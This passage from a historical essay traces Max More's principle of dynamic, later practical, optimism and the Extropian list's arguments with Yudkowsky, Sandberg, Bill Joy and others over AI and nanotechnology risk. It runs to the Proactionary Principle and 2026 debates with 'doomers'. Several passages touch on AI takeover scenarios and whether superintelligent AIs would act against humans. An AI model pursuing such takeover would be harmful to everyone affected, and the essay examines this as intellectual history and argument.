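A passive optimist, by contrast, ignores unpleasant facts and trusts that events will work out. More called this faith. In his example about death, a religious believer relies on an afterlife, while a dynamic optimist exercises, studies diets that might prolong life, and looks into cryonics and uploading. In *The Extropian Principles, v. 3.0*, More (1998) described faith as confidence that an outside force, such as God, the state or extraterrestrials, will solve our problems. A benevolent superintelligence would fit that list. When Yudkowsky wrote in 1998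 that he would have "handed over the responsibility" once a greater intelligence existed, he was closer to what More called faith than to dynamic optimism.

The essay's advice about attention is more awkward. According to More, even dynamic optimists should limit how much bad news they take in, unless it helps them solve a problem. He advised them not to worry about things they can't influence or don't need to deal with. When they do need to understand a difficulty, they should face it directly and treat it as a challenge.

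This is reasonable advice for ordinary setbacks. But people may have to study a new kind of danger for some time before they know whether they can influence it. Clemmensen, for example, changed his mind during 1996 about whether people could influence a superintelligence's morality. If he had followed More's advice strictly, he might have dropped the subject before changing his mind.

More saw no sharp boundary between dynamic optimism and faith. As one precaution, he wanted Extropians to show their ideas to people who shared their general goals but would criticize flights of fancy. He saw little use in testing ideas on people who rejected those goals or could not understand them. Critics who share a goal can find many mistakes in a plan for reaching it, but they are unlikely to call the goal itself a mistake. More also counted militant environmentalists' visions of doomsday as a pessimistic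 view of the universe. Outsiders who predicted disaster could therefore expect a cool reception.

### From "dynamic" to "practical"

The short statement of the principle hardly changed. *Principles Of Extropy*, an outline of several versions, gives the wording of version 2.5, from the early 1990s, when the initials of the five principles spelled "BEST DO IT SO". As in the 1996 text, Extropians were to fuel "dynamic action with positive expectations" while "shunning" blind faith and pessimism. Version 3.0 had seven principles and called this one practical optimism. In it, More dropped the word "dynamic" and put rational optimism "in place of" blind faith and pessimism.

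In *Extropian Principles 3.0*, a post of 12 September, More (1998) explained why he had replaced "dynamic optimism" with "practical optimism". A member called Dan had reported that some people disliked "dynamic". More knew many who liked it, but he accepted that it reminded some of "dynamic tension", the exercise method that the bodybuilder Charles Atlas sold by mail. He thought "active" would have contrasted well with passive optimism but didn't suggest rationality. He chose "practical" because it suggested an optimism that was both active and critical, and didn't sound new-age. He did not mention AI or any other danger. Curt Adams, who had complained about the old name, recalled in January 1999 that several people thought it implied the "brain-dead optimism" of pep talks and sales seminars, although none of them believed that the Extropy Institute meant that.

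The longer text of version 3.0 was easier to misuse. In it, More told Extropians to dismiss "gloom, defeatism, and negativism". He said they should acknowledge problems but not let them "dominate" their thinking. He preferred being for things rather than against them, and creating solutions rather than protesting. Elsewhere in the document, he asked Extropians to avoid both complacence and recklessness. A member could therefore warn about AI without going against the principles, especially if the warning came with a plan. Simply arguing "don't build it" would have been harder to reconcile with them.

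### The exchange of January 1999

The argument over the principle grew out of a thread called "Singularity: Just Say No!" Chris Wolcomb regarded the Singularity as an assault on personal freedom and proposed an "Anti-Singularity Party" to stop it, even if that meant denying other people the freedom to build seed AIs. Wolcomb argued that this was only fighting tyranny with tyranny, because those people would otherwise force everyone else to be assimilated or die out.

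Sandberg answered on 16 January and partly agreed. He accused many members of defeatism in the way they talked about the Singularity, but did not accuse Wolcomb, who wanted to prevent it. He complained that these members treated the Singularity as certain and dismissed counterarguments by saying that the minds involved would be too clever for present reasoning to apply. He wanted people to analyse possible futures and work against the trends they disliked. He objected to Wolcomb's use of force, and suggested that people enhance themselves until they could resist absorption.

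Yudkowsky joined in early on the 18th. "Screw dynamic optimism. The future isn't a playground, it's a minefield," he wrote. More (1999) quoted the passage later that day in *Dynamic optimism*. Yudkowsky was describing the danger of people with weapons. He argued that new technologies always find military uses and that progress keeps lowering the cost of wiping out human life. Wolcomb quoted another part of the same post, in which Yudkowsky argued against delaying a seed AI. He thought it would be ironic if people delayed it and died in grey goo, when the Singularity would have given them a life of extraordinary pleasure. Because Yudkowsky's attack on optimism came in a post that also argued for getting on with AI, the exchange is not a case of More brushing aside a warning about AI.

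More replied that Yudkowsky should find out what the principle meant before equating it with "raving optimism". He wrote, correctly, that its text did not imply a future without dangers or problems. Half an hour later Yudkowsky quoted the sentence about not letting problems dominate and said he disagreed with it. He thought problems *should* dominate. People should worry first about survival and the Singularity, and only afterwards about creating the Culture, the rich and easygoing society of Iain M. Banks's novels. He also thought that, for evolutionary reasons, negative states of mind call up a higher order of intelligence than positive ones. He concluded that "someone has to keep track of the threats".

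Adams replied that the principle ruled out only defeatist states of mind. Fear and worry had their place, he said, but he wanted potential solutions and opportunities to dominate, and he was amazingly more productive when he was enthusiastic. His reading of the principle is generous, since More's list also includes gloom, and somebody who believes humanity will probably die has good reason to feel gloomy.

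Sandberg thought that good and bad moods help with different kinds of problems, and that good moods help with communication and social life, which were especially important in human evolution. He wrote that if people became "humorless nanosurvivalists" while preparing for the Singularity, they might survive it but never reach the Culture. He thought a sane person could be aware of both risks and possibilities.

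That is probably true of one person, but a movement can divide the work. Yudkowsky's closing sentence requires only that *someone* concentrate on threats. More addressed his advice to all Extropians, and if they had all followed it, none of them would have made threats their main concern. He did not apply it very strictly himself, since he warned the list about AI in 1996.

On the 19th Wolcomb used the principle to urge responsibility rather than to dismiss a danger, a use that Yudkowsky might have approved of. Wolcomb listed "dynamic optimism" with rational planning and the writing of scenarios as ways for everyone to take responsibility for the future. Wolcomb concluded that people had to take full responsibility for *how* anyone creates seed AIs, including the algorithms by which the AIs grow.

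### Whether members called AI warnings gloomy

Members sometimes came close to making the charge of pessimism. In 1993 Whitmore complained about "near-luddite" anxiety, though her complaint concerned economic competition with robots. In January 1999, after Yudkowsky predicted that the first uses of nanotechnology would be entirely destructive, Brown teased him: "Nobody does pessimism like a countersphexist, hmm?" (Countersphexist was Yudkowsky's word for the unusual kind of mind he thought he had.) Brown then argued that the people at the Foresight Institute took grey goo seriously and had thought a good deal about how to avoid it.

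Hanson, Forste and Burkhead answered the main AI warnings of 1996 with substantive objections, not just appeals to optimism. The archive is large, and other threads may well contain ruder replies, but optimism does not appear to have ended the discussion in these exchanges.

Writers may still have felt some pressure to sound hopeful. "I hate to be a doomsayer, and generally I am not," Musick wrote in November 1996, before saying that humanity had a serious problem coming. He said he had first begun training his mind in order to enjoy life more, and would do it even if his survival didn't depend on it. He seems to have expected readers to hold doomsaying against him. He also presented the danger much as More recommended, as a challenge that people could meet by their own efforts. But people in all kinds of groups apologize before giving bad news, so his phrase is only weak evidence of a specifically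 Extropian norm.

Members also criticized each other for not being worried enough. On 1 September 1999 a newcomer, Stan Kretler, wrote that he saw few naive technophiles and that taking "controlled sips from a tidal wave" seemed easy enough. Yudkowsky replied that Kretler was a naive technophile. He argued that one person could take controlled sips, but a thousand people couldn't, and neither could two competitors. Three days earlier he had defended fear of nanotechnology, as long as it meant a reasoned belief that weapons are much easier to build than shields, though he thought panic even more dangerous than blind enthusiasm. In 2004 he recalled that people on the list had "bugged" him about his own trust in superintelligences.

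Pessimism did not always favour caution about AI, since someone who expects humans to destroy themselves anyway has less to lose by building a dangerous machine. In the "Just Say No" thread on 27 January 1999, Molloy feared random destruction by an insane AI less than organized violence by humans. Humans, Molloy wrote, had fought five thousand wars in three thousand years and knew better than any crazy machine how to hurt each other. Yudkowsky had argued that an insane AI would have nothing in common with people, whereas insane people at least keep trying to do better. But his own case for building AI quickly relied on an equally low opinion of what people would do with nanotechnology.

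Outsiders tended to notice the optimism first. The *Observer* introduced McClellan's 1995 article by saying that Extropians thought it "time to stop fretting about the future". James Hughes, a sociologist and fellow transhumanist, made a more specific charge, which Yudkowsky quoted and disputed on 6 January 2002. Hughes wrote that members occasionally discussed catastrophic risks on the list but "generally waved off" the danger as either easy to fix or acceptable given the rewards. He linked this to belief in the Singularity, which he called a form of "millennial apocalyptic", a term Yudkowsky objected to as prejudicial.

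Hughes had a point about some of the conclusions. Brown thought the scary stories made no sense, and Yudkowsky himself had been willing to accept even odds of extinction. But "waved off" is a less fair description of how they reached those conclusions, since Yudkowsky and den Otter argued about the odds for a year.

### Bill Joy's warning from outside

Bill Joy co-founded Sun Microsystems, the company in Burkhead's example. In his April 2000 *Wired* article "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", Joy (2000) warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology could put mass destruction within the reach of small groups or individuals. He dated his unease to the autumn of 1998, when he met the inventor Ray Kurzweil at a conference. He proposed *relinquishment*, which meant giving up research into the most dangerous technologies.

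Joy quoted a long passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, about what a small elite might do with everybody else once machines did all the work. A ruthless elite might exterminate them, a humane one might reduce the birth rate until they died out, and a soft-hearted one might keep them comfortable in purposeless lives. Kaczynski had killed three people in a campaign against industrial society. Joy condemned the killings, but the quotation can't have helped him with readers who already suspected him of being a Luddite.

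Joy also spoke that April at a Stanford symposium on whether robots would replace humanity by 2100, and a list member who attended sent in a report. Another member had described Joy as the panel's entire anti-technology side, but the reporter disagreed because Joy seemed to think only some technology was bad. The reporter granted that many of Joy's concerns were valid, but thought his scaremongering and authoritarian approach seemed designed to win fame. The nanotechnology researcher Ralph Merkle answered Joy largely with wisecracks, which made the reporter cringe despite thinking Merkle was right. Joy had put the chance of human extinction at 30–50%. The reporter did not reject the idea, and remarked that neither the other speakers nor the list gave the impression that extinction could be ruled out.

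One member's report can't represent the whole list, but this member accepted the danger while disliking both the remedy and the man proposing it. A charge of pessimism doesn't distinguish opinions about the danger from opinions about the remedy.

Some critics answered Joy in detail. *Why the future needs Bill Joy* reprinted his whole essay and argued, among other things, that an atom-for-atom copy of a person would be just as human as a clone. Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy*, under the joke heading "relinquishment-regarded-as-harmful dept.", reported the computer scientist Michael Dertouzos's argument that people can't tell even now whether cars have been good or bad on balance, so they can hardly decide in advance which technologies to forgo. He added that faster chips will not necessarily be smarter, and he wanted to wait and find out about the potential dangers.

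But if people are that bad at judging consequences, they are also bad at judging whether a technology will be safe. Waiting is a good policy for dangers that grow slowly and give warning, but Clemmensen and Leitl imagined sudden takeovers that would come without warning.

Den Otter and Leitl proposed restrictions at least as harsh as Joy's, and both got long replies. They were familiar to the other members, and den Otter at least wanted to become posthuman himself. But Joy was a famous outsider who wanted to give up part of the future the Extropians hoped for. This fits More's advice to take criticism from people who share one's goals.

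### The Proactionary Principle

In about 2004 More turned from advice about attitudes to a procedure for making decisions, which he called the Proactionary Principle. He meant it as an alternative to the precautionary principle, under which governments may restrict something that threatens serious harm before scientists have proved the harm. More put the burden of proof on people who want a restriction. He said they should judge risks by the evidence, not by public alarm, and consider the restriction's drawbacks, including the benefits people would lose. Any restriction should be proportionate to the size and probability of the harm, and known and proven threats should take priority over hypothetical ones.

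The bias towards action, the interest in opportunities and the suspicion of fear all come straight from dynamic optimism. But More no longer told people to limit how much bad news they took in. Someone applying the procedure has to examine the dangers thoroughly, however depressing they are, which partly answers Yudkowsky's complaint of 1999.

The rules conflict when applied to superhuman AI. Suppose that it has a 5% chance of killing everyone and would otherwise prevent every death from then on. Counting only the eight billion people alive today, the expected toll is 400 million deaths. About 60 million people die each year, so under proportionality a delay of up to nearly seven years would be justified if it removed the whole risk. But if proven threats come first, the 60 million annual deaths take priority over the 400 million, which are hypothetical. The deaths from AI would stay hypothetical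 until they happened, so this rule would never give them priority in time to prevent them. The example is invented, but the conflict arises with any disaster that can only happen once.

### More on AI risk since 2023

In his article "Existential Risk vs. Existential Opportunity", More applied this way of thinking to AI. Wood (2023), in *The rise of AI*, objected that the article implied only two choices, stopping advanced AI out of fear or hurrying towards its benefits. The objection is good, and the Proactionary Principle supports it, because the Principle allows proportionate restrictions, which can fall anywhere between a ban and no restriction at all.

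His later essays deal with the speed of change as well as the danger. In his newsletter, *Extropic Thoughts*, More published "Putting Brakes on the Singularity" on 22 June 2025 and "The Non-Singular Singularity" on 24 August. In the June essay he argued that economics and other non-technical factors would slow AI's practical effects. A reader's comment on the August essay quotes More asking whether people could keep "AC" but avoid an "IE", presumably accelerating change and an intelligence explosion. He evidently does not think people must simply welcome runaway self-improvement.

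Reletter's *Extropic Thoughts*, a directory entry for the newsletter, summarizes an essay from about November 2025 in which Max More rejects two "favorite arguments of AI 'doomers'". The first is an analogy to the physicists' check, before the first nuclear test, that the bomb would not ignite the atmosphere. The second is an analogy to the international ban on CFCs, which damage the ozone layer. More thought both analogies failed because they involved small, controllable systems and quantifiable risks, whereas AI is global, diffuse and uncertain.

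He is more convincing about CFCs, since a ban on a few chemicals is easier to enforce than a ban on software. The comparison with the bomb may help his opponents. The physicists went ahead after calculating that the atmosphere was safe, and if nobody can do the equivalent calculation for AI, that is not a reason to worry less.

By this time critics were using the word *doomer* to make the charge of pessimism. The word describes both a person's mood and their conclusion, and Mindplex used it for the side opposed to transhumanists in the January 2026 debate. Max More still argued with the doomers' reasons, but his newsletter is also described as offering positive views of the future, "against fearmongering".

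More's optimism no longer extends to how soon advances will come. *A conversation with Max More* reports that the AI boom had made Prisco far more hopeful about rapid progress, while More had become more cautious. More doubted that current kinds of language models would lead to superintelligence or solve ageing in the near term, and he expected regulation and culture to slow the adoption of new technology. AI has continued to advance quickly, so relying on having plenty of time would be risky. Even if superintelligence took a long time to arrive, it would still be uncertain what it would do.

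*Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026), an unsigned summary, gives the fullest account of More's part in the January debate. It reports that he did not claim the risk was zero. Besides pointing to what people would lose by doing without AI, he argued that preventing it would take a worldwide authoritarian regime, which he thought was itself an existential threat to human freedom. This worry about coercion goes back to the *Principles*, in which More opposed dangerous concentrations of power and distrusted central control by experts.

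Max More found Yudkowsky's scenarios compelling as stories but not as proof. He asked why many AIs with different starting points, training and pressures would all end up acting against humans, and why they wouldn't make trade-offs or settle for enough. Yudkowsky replied that something with a thousand objectives, "none of which is friendly to you", will look to you just like something with one. This is a good answer to the question about variety, because AIs with otherwise different goals could all lack a reason to spare people. It is a weaker answer to the question about settling for enough, because an AI with modest goals might leave people what they need even if it isn't friendly.
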